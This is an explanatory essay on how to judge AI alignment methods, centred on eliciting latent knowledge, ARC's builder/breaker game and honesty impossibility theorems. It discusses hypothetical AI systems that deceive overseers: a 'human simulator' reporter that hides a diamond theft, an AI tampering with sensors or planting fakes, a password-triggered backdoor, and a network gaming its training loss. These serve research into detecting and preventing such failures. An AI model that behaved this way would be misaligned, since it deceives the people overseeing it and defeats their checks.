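Some methods use only an AI's behavior, while others also use the computation that produces it. Whether the class includes the second kind matters a great deal for ELK. An honest reporter translates what the AI knows into human terms. Another possible reporter predicts what a human would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If the humans who label the training data make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so a method that scores only those answers can't favor the honest reporter, except by luck.

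If only such methods counted as "any method", a judge would have to excuse a developer who ended up with the wrong reporter. ARC advised contestants to look elsewhere. It suspected that better data alone would not solve ELK and that a solution would probably have to "open up the black box", using a training objective that depends on the model's structure as well as its behavior. ARC didn't rule out proposals based on behavior, but held them to a higher standard. It thought the most plausible way for one to succeed would be to make the objective computationally hard to game, perhaps by having the AI help compute it.

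Access to the internals doesn't guarantee an answer either. Christiano and colleagues note that if a single neuron recorded whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could find it and read it. But in the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the internals, and may be harder to specify than the predictor itself. An interpretation can then include structure that the researchers hoped to find but that isn't there. If these methods count, a judge can no longer excuse a failure merely because the two reporters behaved alike in training. Someone still has to investigate whether a method that reads the internals would have succeeded.

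Which methods count as "any method" should depend on the access people have to the model. A developer has the complete model, so its comparison class should include methods that examine the model's internals. An outside auditor who can only send the model questions should be compared with other question-based audits. The developer can't excuse a failure by showing that every question-based audit would also have failed, because it could have examined the internals.

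### Comparing with a method that knows more

It is sometimes useful to compare a method with one that has information nobody could have had in time. Computer scientists do this for *online* algorithms, which have to act on each request before they see the next one. They compare an online algorithm with the best *offline* algorithm, which knows the whole sequence in advance.

*Amortized Efficiency Of List Update and Paging Rules* (Sleator and Tarjan, 1985) is the founding work. One of its problems concerns a list that a computer searches from the front, so items near the back take longer to reach. The "move-to-front" rule moves each requested item to the front. Sleator and Tarjan proved that the rule's total time stays within a constant factor of the optimum among a wide class of rules. Other natural rules don't have this property, including one that orders items by how often people have requested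 them. So the comparison separates good rules from bad ones, even though it allows all of them to fall short of the optimum.

Sleator and Tarjan also studied paging, in which a computer has to decide what to remove from a small, fast memory to make room for something new. The "least recently used" rule removes whatever has gone unused for longest. They showed that this rule is less efficient than the best offline rule by a factor that depends on the size of the fast memory, and that no online rule does better. Criticizing the rule for falling short of perfect foresight would be a universal objection, since every other online rule falls short by at least as much.

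This approach is now called *competitive analysis*, and the worst ratio between the two costs is the *competitive ratio*. ARC uses "competitive" differently, to compare an aligned system with an unaligned one, whereas competitive analysis compares an algorithm with one that knows the future.

The textbook example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10. A skier finds out how long the season lasts only when it ends. Someone who knew in advance would rent for a short season and buy on the first day of a long one, paying the number of days or 10, whichever is smaller. A skier without this knowledge can't match that in every season, because it requires renting on the first day if the season lasts one day and buying on the first day if the season is long.

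Suppose that the skier rents for *k* days and then buys on day *k* + 1. The worst outcome is that the season ends on the day of the purchase:

| Days of renting before buying | Worst season | Skier pays | Ideal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 10 days | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 15 days | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |

Nine days is the best choice. In the worst season, the skier pays *k* + 10. For *k* up to 9, the ideal cost is *k* + 1, so the ratio is 1 + 9/(*k* + 1), which falls as *k* rises and reaches 1.9 at *k* = 9. For larger *k*, the ideal cost stays at 10, so the ratio is 1 + *k*/10 and rises again. If the skier never buys, the ratio has no bound, because the season can go on indefinitely.

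So no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.9. A skier can do better on average by choosing at random. If she flips a coin to decide whether to rent for five days or nine before buying, she expects to pay at most 1.75 times the ideal cost, as long as the season's length doesn't depend on the coin.

When the comparison method has more information than the real method, the standard should require the real method to stay within a bounded factor of it. That factor should be close to the lowest achievable with the real method's information. Allowing a factor of 3 would pass the skier who buys after four days, and allowing only 1.5 would fail every deterministic rule.

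The same calculation applies to some decisions about AI oversight. Suppose a developer can pay people 1 unit a day to review an AI's work, or pay 10 units once for an automated monitor that does the job equally well. The developer doesn't know how long the AI will stay in service. If it pays for human review for the first nine days and then buys the monitor, it will never spend more than 1.9 times what it would have spent had it known.

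A bounded factor makes sense for costs like these, but not for an irreversible disaster. If a method with perfect foresight would have saved the power grid and the real method loses it, it isn't useful to say that the real method came within a factor of 1.9. For such failures, the comparison methods should have only the information the developer could have had before the first irreversible choice.

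### Whether "do not build it" counts

The last choice has the largest effect. Let *n* be the method of not building the system. If success means only that the developer's own AI causes no disaster, *n* succeeds in every case. The condition "if some method *b* succeeds in *w*" is then always met, so the standard becomes the absolute guarantee, ∃a ∀w S(a, w). Only *n* is certain to meet it, and a developer can't learn from *n* how to build anything. If success instead means that no AI causes a disaster, no method succeeds in the few cases where somebody else builds a dangerous system regardless.

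If success also requires competitiveness, adding *n* (not building) to the comparison class has no effect, because *n* then fails in every case. An author who wants to count not building must therefore change the definition of success as well as the comparison class.

The same economic pressure is a reason to leave *n* out. If one cautious developer decides not to build, others still have an incentive to build. ARC wants to remove that incentive by offering a safe system that is nearly as capable.

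Christiano made the same distinction in a discussion under *My research methodology*. He had written that an AI searching for ingenious ways to kill him would be a failure that felt preventable. A commenter replied that this was trivial, since an untrained person's death while trying to tame a lion is also preventable. Christiano answered that it wasn't trivial "unless you mean by not running AI". Not running AI may be excellent advice, but it doesn't help anyone compare alignment methods.

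Leaving out the option of not building also causes a problem. Another commenter asked Christiano whether the facts might show that some kind of AI is almost impossible to align, so that people should push against building it. Under a standard that compares only ways of building, such evidence would excuse a method's failure in more cases, but it could never count against building the system. A developer could therefore fully meet the standard with a system that nobody should build.

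The argument from competition also weakens if developers can agree to hold back. According to the reply about human-recognizable concepts in the contest discussion, the idea might still work in practice if the loss of ability was modest and developers coordinated to avoid the more dangerous approach. ARC did not want a solution of that form, but a government or a group of companies might. They could put weaker and more expensive systems in the comparison class, which is a less drastic change than adding *n*.

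Leaving *n* out is best for comparing ways of building, but the omission should be stated, because meeting the standard then does not show that building is permissible. Deciding whether to deploy requires a separate test.

| Choice | If the class is narrow | If the class is wide |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Near the benchmark's cost: the judge excuses failures that only an unaffordable method could avoid | No limit: fewer excuses, though for ELK nobody knows how many fewer |
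| Human time and help | Observers only: the judge excuses mistakes that an operator could have corrected | Everyone the developer could assign: those excuses disappear |
| Information | Behavior only: the judge excuses failure to separate systems that behave alike | Internals too: the judge excuses it only if reading them wouldn't have helped |
| Foresight | Same information as the real method: no allowance for falling short | Knowledge of the future: the judge excuses extra cost up to a stated factor |
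| Not building | Left out: the judge excuses every case in which all ways of building fail | Counted, with safety alone as success: the judge excuses almost nothing |

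## Checking that a failure case leaves room for success

Once the comparison class is settled, a reviewer has to check two things for each failure case a critic describes: that the method would fail, and that something else in the class could have succeeded. ARC's builder and breaker game is useful for this. ARC didn't design it to apply a relative standard, but two of its rules serve much the same purpose.

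Christiano and colleagues describe a round in five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a partly described world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope the strategy will produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, perhaps by asking for details until an inconsistency appears, or that the strategy would produce the good reporter after all.

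If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, ARC often lets the builder first revise the reporter from step 3, using ideas from the bad reporter.

### A round with the SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building with a camera and many sensors and machines that protect a diamond. The AI's predictor forecasts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. As in Christiano's first worked example, the AI picks the plan whose predicted video people would rate highest, and that plan might replace the diamond with a fake.

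To catch this, the reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions. In these examples, a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and label the examples confidently. Some examples include tampering, but only obvious tampering. The builder hopes the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can't tell what happened.

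In step 2, the breaker supposes that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*. This is a network of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows leading into it. After fixing the variables it has observed, the predictor can calculate probabilities for all the others. The breaker also supposes that people reason with their own Bayes net, made of different variables.

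In an example with invented numbers, a thief may cover the camera with a picture of the diamond. If the picture is up, the thief always takes the diamond, but the video still shows a diamond. Without the picture, the diamond disappears 1% of the time and the video shows the truth. The predictor correctly computes that the plan under consideration has a 99% chance of putting up the picture, so it assigns a 99% chance to the diamond being gone and a 99.99% chance to the video showing it. A person who can't follow the plan assumes that such pictures are up only 0.1% of the time, so after watching a video that shows the diamond, they think there is about a 0.1% chance that it is gone.

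In step 3, the builder describes the reporter they want, which ARC calls the *direct translator*. It converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points the diamond occupies and sets the human variable to match. In the example, it answers that the diamond is gone.

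The breaker's bad reporter in step 4 is the *human simulator*, which answers with whatever a person would believe after seeing the actions, the video so far and the forecast video. In the example, it answers that the diamond is safe.

| Situation | Human belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | safe | safe | safe |
| Training: obvious theft | gone | gone | gone |
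| Later: hidden theft | safe | gone | safe |

Both reporters therefore match every correct label in training. If a person mislabels one of 10,000 questions, the human simulator repeats the mistake and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,999. ARC mostly sets such mistakes aside, because getting the direct translator seems hard even without them.

In step 5, the builder might object that no real AI reasons with one tidy Bayes net. ARC agrees, but keeps the case because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Christiano and colleagues also tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. The breaker therefore wins the round, although nobody has shown whether gradient descent would find the human simulator.

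### What the model has to know

The breaker can't win just by pointing to a wrong answer. ARC requires three conditions:

- **The model understood the question.** It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- **The answer was unambiguously wrong.** Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is clearly a robbery. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case, which ARC ignores.
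- **The model knew that the answer was wrong.** This is most likely when the model correctly predicts what people will observe because of an event, while its answer denies that the event happened.

The hidden theft meets all three conditions. In particular, the predictor is nearly certain that the video will show a diamond because it expects the picture to be up.

The third condition excuses a failure when the predictor lacks the relevant information, since no reporter can pass on information that the predictor doesn't have. Suppose that a person operating the vault thinks of a trick that even the predictor fails to detect. The direct translator would then also report that the diamond is safe, because that is what the predictor's variables indicate.

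The requirement for an unambiguous error excludes other cases. If people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, an AI that knows about viruses may have no clearly correct answer to their questions about miasma. ARC also considers a man with tiny machines in his brain. If the machines make him say "7" when someone asks for a random number, it is acceptable for the AI to attribute this to chance, since people have no better explanation for a random choice. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the AI would be wrong to say he learned this in school.

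Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and they leave the final decision about what a model knows to human judgment. One sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that improves its performance because the feature tracks the truth. They argue that a precise definition isn't urgent as long as every known strategy has failures that nobody would dispute.

Whether the predictor's ignorance excuses a method's failure also depends on the comparison class. ARC's problem is to get a model to report what it knows, so the predictor's knowledge is fixed. If the class includes adding another camera or training a better-informed predictor, one of those methods might have caught the thief. The reviewer should then check whether any method in the class could have supplied the missing knowledge.

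### A good reporter that training might not find

Step 3 is the second rule that applies a relative standard. By describing the direct translator, the builder shows that a good outcome is possible in the SmartVault case. The predictor has the information, and a program that reports it could exist.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general what the translator should compute, or even why a suitable translation should exist. ARC makes this step easy by choosing cases where the right behavior is clear, and would consider less clear ones only after solving these. If a builder can't describe a good reporter, ARC has a reason to postpone the case, but this doesn't prove that the case is unsolvable.

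However, the relative standard is about whether a *method* could succeed, and a reporter is only what a method produces. A good reporter may exist even if no method could find it, just as a burglar with an hour to spare may have no way of finding the ten-digit code that opens a safe.

A method has to find the right translator for whatever predictor training produces. "Install this particular direct translator" would succeed in this case only by luck, like "always left" in the power-grid example, because a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. In ARC's illustration, it might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. If training had arranged the variables differently, the same translator would give nonsense answers.

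A good reporter can exist even when a large class of methods can't reliably find it. Friedl (2026) proves in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

A training objective that favors the direct translator in the case at hand would be better evidence that the case is solvable. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept. If the translator is simpler, the penalty favors it when the two otherwise score equally.

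The breaker replies by making the predictor larger. This can make the translator more complicated, while the human simulator stays the same size. Suppose the simulator always needs a million parameters, and the translator needs 1% as many parameters as the predictor has. The penalty then favors the translator only if the predictor has fewer than 100 million parameters.

The reviewer can use this threshold to separate the cases. Below 100 million parameters, a specific method might work, so the original strategy's failure starts to count against it. Above that size, a good reporter still exists, but the penalty favors the wrong one, so the builder has to find another method. Even below the threshold, the builder should show that gradient descent would reach the translator within the computing budget.

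Experiments could provide more evidence if the data can distinguish an honest reporter from one that imitates a reviewer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training an honest persona to reveal what a model knows. If a reviewer who sees only the model's output could have produced the training data, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that reviewer. The data therefore comes from an external model that is shown a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and which response each produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under many labeled levels of oversight, in the hope that the model can then behave as an ideal evaluator would want.

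The most informative test of either method would use questions whose answers the researchers know, but which would have fooled even the best-informed reviewer used in training. Correct answers would be evidence that the method can find something like the direct translator in those cases. They would be weaker evidence about a much larger model, for the same reason that the complexity penalty might stop working.

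Without such evidence, a description of a good reporter leaves a lot of doubt. Christiano had described the direct translator in detail and still gave only about a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case. A reviewer who has only such a description should record that a good outcome exists but that it is unclear whether any method could achieve it.

### How plausible a failure story must be

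The builder can also win by showing that the breaker's story is implausible. In the comments on *My research methodology*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides that a story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he considers a story plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he called "a pretty low bar".

Even so, he rules out stories in which the model is too weak to use language or understand roughly what people want. ARC also ignores a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because it expects ordinary techniques to prevent such quirks.

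Christiano's story about an AI that simulates atoms shows what to do when a story contains a mistake. The story describes how imitative generalization, the search for a model of the world that helps people predict the data, could fail. In it, the AI reads the video data directly off its simulation of the computer that stores it. Facts about how atoms make up people or diamonds would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. People can then predict the video but can't tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

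Christiano found this story inconsistent but could repair it, because the failure doesn't depend on atoms. The failure only requires a model that people can't connect to anything familiar, and he concluded that the repaired story could probably happen. When a builder finds a contradiction in a story, the reviewer should check whether the breaker can fix the contradiction and keep the failure.

A commenter on the same essay asked how this approach compares with other ways of reviewing alignment methods, and proposed a scale:

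| Kind of review | When the reviewer is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the method works |
| Typical-case | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
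| Security mindset | There is also an explicit argument that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter placed Christiano at "worst-case", but said this depended on the meaning of "plausible". A loose meaning makes his approach ordinary paranoia, and a strict one makes it typical-case review. Christiano saw no need for a firm line between worst-case review and ordinary paranoia. As research continues, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible, until it is obviously not worth worrying about. He saw security mindset as a later stage of the same work, when researchers have failed to find a failure story for long enough that they can try to explain why there isn't one. He also expected experiments to replace more of the theory as the work progressed.

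If the bar for failure stories is low, the breaker can also use it against every other method that might have succeeded in the case. When each of those methods is presumed to fail until someone proves otherwise, nearly every case looks unsolvable, and a reviewer applying a relative standard excuses nearly every failure. To prevent this, the reviewer should hold the case fixed while testing the alternatives. If the breaker adds a detail to defeat another method, that creates a new case, and the original method's failure in the old one still counts.

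Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, adapts the game to probabilities in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The builder argues that a method will probably work and states the assumptions behind the argument. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but their probability now matters. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With 10 coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which might be too high if the result would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the chance is negligible.

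Demski adds that an unlikely counterexample can still be a serious problem if the breaker could obviously produce many more like it. Fifty different stories with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each could add up to a 5% chance of failure.

The commenter TurnTrout complained that researchers who play the game tend to treat one speculative danger after another as settled, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". TurnTrout would rather use experiments to find out what conditions make a danger real. Demski replied that the game allows this, because a builder can respond to a counterexample by testing the assumption it challenges. But he admitted he was biased against such evidence, since he didn't see how to generalize confidently from current systems to highly capable ones. An experiment can still settle whether an assumption holds for the system under review, which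 may be all a particular case requires.

### Who has to prove what

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that certain failures are possible, and the builder has to show that they aren't. One proposal is to predict what many hypothetical sensors would show, so that people have a better chance of noticing tampering. The breaker imagines that the AI has secretly built tiny machines that replace everything in the room with convincing fakes. If someone breaks an egg to check, the machines imitate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly produce a yolk. The builder can't dismiss this case just because it is far-fetched.

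This burden can be very hard to meet. To refute the counterexample about gradient descent and science, a builder might keep asking whether people could learn a fact in some particular way. The breaker could answer "no" every time without any obvious contradiction.

The rule makes sense for researchers deciding what to work on next, because wrongly rejecting a method may waste some of their time, but trusting a bad one could be disastrous. It is less helpful for comparing two finished methods, because it only covers whether a failure could happen. Someone still has to show whether another method would have succeeded.

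A relative standard should therefore assign this second burden too. A reasonable rule is that critics who want a failure to count must name another method and argue that it succeeds in the same case, while defenders who want it excused must argue that no method in the class could succeed. If neither can, the reviewer leaves the question open.

### A substitution test for universal objections

A reviewer can quickly check whether an objection is universal by restating it without the method's name and applying it to three methods that work differently, including the original. An objection that defeats only the original is *specific*, and one that defeats only methods that share some feature is *class-wide*. If it defeats all three, the reviewer should treat it as universal until someone finds a method it does not defeat.

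ARC and Demski don't use this test, but they do care how many methods an objection rules out. Demski wants counterexamples to rule out as many similar proposals as possible, and Christiano looks for failure stories that apply to whole families of algorithms. Broad objections save work, as long as they don't rule out every possible method.

Consider three ways to detect tampering in the SmartVault:

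- **Easy questions:** the developer trains a reporter on situations that people fully understand.
- **Hidden sensors:** the developer installs extra sensors that the predictor doesn't have to forecast, and shows their readings to the people who label the training data.
- **Short experiments:** a second AI looks for actions that would expose tampering. If it finds a short enough sequence, the developer concludes that something is wrong. This method doesn't train a reporter.

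The specific objection is that short experiments could make a heavily tampered vault look safer than an untouched one. The Alignment Research Center supposes that if an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering, it takes *N* steps to undo the work and reveal the problem. Tampering for 200 steps then takes 10 steps to reveal, and tampering for 2,100 steps takes 200. The second AI could make an untouched vault look suspicious in 111 steps, by tampering with it for 110 and revealing this in one more.

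Stated without the method's name, the objection is that heavy tampering can take longer to reveal than a false alarm takes to create. This doesn't affect the other two methods, because neither measures how long tampering takes to reveal.

The human simulator, a reporter that predicts the labelers' answers, scores as well as an honest reporter. This is an objection to a whole class of methods. It defeats the easy-questions method, as the SmartVault round showed. It also defeats hidden sensors, because the reporter can predict what all the sensors will show and what a person would conclude from them. The AI might work out where the hidden sensors are from what it knows of the developer's past actions. The objection doesn't apply to short experiments, because they have no labelers to imitate.

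The objection applies to methods that score a reporter only by comparing its answers with human judgments. It doesn't apply to a complexity penalty, which can favor one of two reporters that give identical answers. The objection therefore counts against methods that only compare answers whenever the penalty, or anything else in the comparison class, would have worked.

Suppose a critic objects that the AI could behave badly in a situation nobody thought of. This universal objection applies to all three methods, and to any others the developer might try, so it gives no reason to choose between them. The critic can make it more useful by describing the situation, how the AI reasons in it and why this leads to harm. The reviewer can then apply the test again to the more detailed objection.

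An objection can also change category when the comparison class changes. TurnTrout discusses the argument that part of a neural network might model its own training process and aim for a low *loss* (the error score that training tries to reduce), and that training would then strengthen this part. He rejects the argument and points out that it would work "against literally any loss function", even a perfect one. If the comparison class contains only networks trained with a loss function, the objection is universal and doesn't help developers choose between them. It becomes class-wide if engineers could write the control software by hand instead, and they may then have a good reason to do so. TurnTrout also notes that the argument is no less credible for having such a sweeping conclusion. A developer who finds it convincing should reconsider training a network at all.

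## Showing that no method could work in a given case

The evidence that no method in the comparison class could have succeeded comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

| Grade | What someone has shown | Whether it earns an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every known method fails | No, the question stays open |
| 2 | Every method in a defined class provably fails | Yes, if that class contains the whole comparison class |
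| 3 | Every method within a budget fails, given a stated assumption | Yes, if the budget is large enough, until someone refutes the assumption |
| 4 | Nothing physically possible succeeds | Yes, for any comparison class |

ARC's counterexamples to ELK strategies belong to the first grade.

At the second grade, someone has proved that no method in a particular class could work. They chose the class, often because it was easy to reason about. A method outside it might still work, so the proof doesn't excuse an alignment method that fails.

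An argument of the third grade covers every method that fits within a budget, including methods nobody has invented yet, but it relies on an assumption, usually that some calculation is hard. Suppose an AI misbehaves whenever someone types a secret 128-bit password, and its code contains the password only in scrambled form. If guessing is the fastest way to undo the scrambling, a developer who makes a trillion guesses a second will need about 5 billion billion years on average, so no developer can find the password. However, a developer who recognizes the part of the code that checks the password can still fix the AI by deleting that part.

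The fourth grade is rare in alignment, where most real disputes are about the second and third grades. Radioactive decay is an example of the fourth. According to standard physics, no method can predict exactly when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so a judge can excuse that failure without asking what resources the method had.

### Failing somewhere and failing here

Even a correct proof may have the wrong form for a judge's purposes. With ¬ for "not", two claims are easy to confuse:

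- Unsolvable case: ∃w ∀a ¬S(a, w). There is a case *w* in which every method *a* fails.
- No absolute guarantee: ∀a ∃w ¬S(a, w). Every method *a* fails in some case *w*, which can be a different case for each method.

Cases 1 and 2 of the power-grid example fit only the second claim, because each is solvable on its own. Many impossibility theorems have this form. They can support an excuse for a group of lookalike cases, but not for any single case. (Sorting the theorems below by their form is a derivation. The researchers who proved them don't discuss the relative standard.)

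### Two theorems about honest answers

Friedl and four co-authors prove two theorems about ELK, one of each form. They describe the problem with *causal influence diagrams*, in which nodes represent variables and arrows show which variables affect which. Circles are facts about the world, squares are the agent's decisions, and diamonds are the score the agent is trained to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a square means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

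In the first example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, but nobody measures it directly. The developers can't compare an answer about sunshine with the truth, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

The probabilities in a diagram can change. Temperature reports from a hotter country might average 20°C instead of 10°C, and a jammed wind gauge might always show "no wind". Each set of probabilities is a *distribution*. An agent is *robustly capable* if, for every distribution, it chooses the policy with the highest expected score. Such an agent stops relying on the wind gauge once it learns the gauge is jammed.

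An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A referee who trusts a 99% accurate linesman will sometimes make an honest but wrong call. Friedl and co-authors prove that, in suitable environments, the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable and informed agent. This suggests the obvious training strategy of rewarding true answers.

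Their example about computer code shows the difficulty. An agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect, using training labels from a human engineer. All the labels are right, because the training code contains no faults that the engineer would miss. Later, the agent has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. One policy is to report whether the code is correct, and another is to report what the engineer would say, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault. Friedl and co-authors call an agent with the second policy an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be human.

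Their Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some on another distribution. It also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent*, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may return any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Under these conditions it may return an evaluation simulator. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define two scoring rules. The first gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, and the second gives a point for matching the evaluator's verdict.
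2. In training, the evaluator's verdict is always the answer that is most probably true, so the same policies are optimal under both rules.
3. Take an agent that is optimal under the second rule on every distribution. In training, it is also optimal under the first.
4. An indifferent strategy may return any agent that is optimal in training, so it may return this one.
5. On a question that the evaluator gets wrong, this agent repeats the mistake. It earns a point under the second rule and none under the first.

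The proof is short because it assumes indifference, meaning that a strategy may return any agent that is optimal in training. The only remaining step is to find a dishonest agent among them.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose the engineer approves every piece of code that has a certain timing fault, and 2% of the training code has it. An honest agent matches 98% of the labels, while an evaluation simulator matches all of them, so only the simulator is optimal.

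Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 2% of the code, an agent's best guess about each label is still the correct label, so both policies score 98%.

Theorem 5.1 has the form a judge needs, since it shows that every strategy that returns a robustly capable agent fails in a case where the evaluator makes learnable mistakes. But it has more conditions than Theorem 5.2. It holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, as long as the best policy depends on the distribution and the agent's answer doesn't affect anything else that influences the score. It therefore doesn't cover an AI whose answers change what the evaluator sees next, or an agent that falls short of the optimum, perhaps because the developers stopped training before it learned the engineer's blind spots.

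### How far the honesty theorems reach

Theorem 5.2 rules out certainty but doesn't give a probability of failure. If a strategy produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000, the developers still couldn't be certain that the next agent would be honest. Training happens to favor honest agents in some cases and simulators in others. An indifferent strategy succeeds in the first kind of case, so those cases are solvable. A judge can use the theorem to excuse the two kinds as a group when the comparison class contains only indifferent strategies.

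A developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by using a strategy that isn't indifferent, but the strategy has to favor the honest agent over the evaluation simulator in particular. Friedl and co-authors give the example of a strategy that keeps training until the agent is capable enough, which doesn't help because both agents can reach the threshold. A complexity penalty might favor the honest agent if it is simpler, and so might an objective that depends on the model's internal computation. Friedl and co-authors suggest getting feedback from interpretability methods, which examine that computation. Their theorem doesn't settle whether any of these would work.

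Better labels solve only part of the problem. Suppose a software company has 500 old programs that its engineers approved and that later failed because of hidden faults. If the developers train on these programs and label them "incorrect", an agent that imitates the original engineers gets all 500 wrong, while one that imitates an engineer with hindsight gets them right but still misses any fault that nobody has discovered. The theorem now applies to the better-informed evaluator instead of the original one, and the agent's mistakes begin at harder programs than before.

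Another way economists encourage honesty is a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works because the auctioneer hands over the object. Friedl and co-authors point out that a solution to ELK has to produce an agent that answers honestly when people ask, with no reward at stake.

Both theorems also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This removes one of ARC's main difficulties, the mismatch between human concepts and the predictor's. Without shared variables, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. The assumption makes the theorems more striking, since dishonesty is possible even in this easier setting. It also makes some ways around them look more promising than they are. For example,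 a complexity penalty is more likely to favor an honest reporter if the reporter doesn't have to translate between two sets of concepts.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Some theorems prove that reaching a goal takes some minimum amount of resources, but not that anyone will fail to reach it. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents start with their own probabilities for these states and update them as they exchange messages. They finish when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

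The final version of the work, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, contains the most general lower bound. There are objectives and starting probabilities for which any protocol must exchange at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. "On the order of" conceals a constant factor, so the formula doesn't give exact numbers of bits. The examples below set the constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2:

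| Objectives (M) | Agents (N) | Error (ε) | Bits | Time at 1 billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 24 | Far less than a second |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1/1,024 | 10 trillion | About 2.8 hours |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 × 10³¹ | About 480 trillion years |

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the total number of bits, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Halving the error has a smaller effect. In the first row, halving it to 1/16 raises the total only from 24 bits to 32.

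Whether the second row describes an unsolvable case depends on whether the agents are computers or people. Computers can send 10 trillion bits in an afternoon. If the 1,000 agents share the work equally, each has to supply 10 billion bits, which would take a person about 317 years of answering one yes-or-no question every second without sleeping. The lower bound is the same for both, but it rules out agreement only for people, who can't send that many bits in a lifetime. Nayebi proves that agreement is always possible in this model when communication is unlimited, by constructing a protocol that reaches it.

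The bound also concerns the worst objectives and starting probabilities, so a judge has to check that the case at hand resembles them. Starting probabilities can greatly affect the number of messages needed. Nayebi cites a result by Scott Aaronson that two agents who start with the same probabilities can agree within ε after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states the task has. If ε and δ are both 0.1 and the constants are again set to 1, this is 1,000 messages. When the agents start with different probabilities, Nayebi's protocol needs up to about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. With the same values, that comes to 1,000,010,000 messages for a task with a billion states. This is an upper limit for one protocol, so a faster one may exist.

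Nayebi proves higher lower bounds for narrower classes of protocols. In one class, each bit can change the probabilities only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct a shared starting point in a prescribed way. They must then exchange at least on the order of M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the starting probabilities are. With two objectives, two agents, an error of 1/8, a billion states and a ν of 0.5, this is about 4 billion bits, compared with 24 under the general bound. Someone who cites the 4 billion figure to excuse a failure has to show that the comparison class contains only protocols of this kind.

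For two agents with limited computing power, shared starting probabilities and one objective, Nayebi calculates a number of steps far greater than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one protocol. It is a good reason not to rely on that protocol's guarantee, but it doesn't show that every protocol is slow, so it doesn't excuse a method for failing.

These results are the basis for the two "no-gos" in the slides *Alignment UKAISI 2025*. Aligning an AI to all human values is hopeless when the number of separate objectives is astronomical, as in the table's last row. The most direct way to avoid this is to agree on fewer objectives. Nayebi has proposed a small set for *corrigibility*, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it and switch it off.

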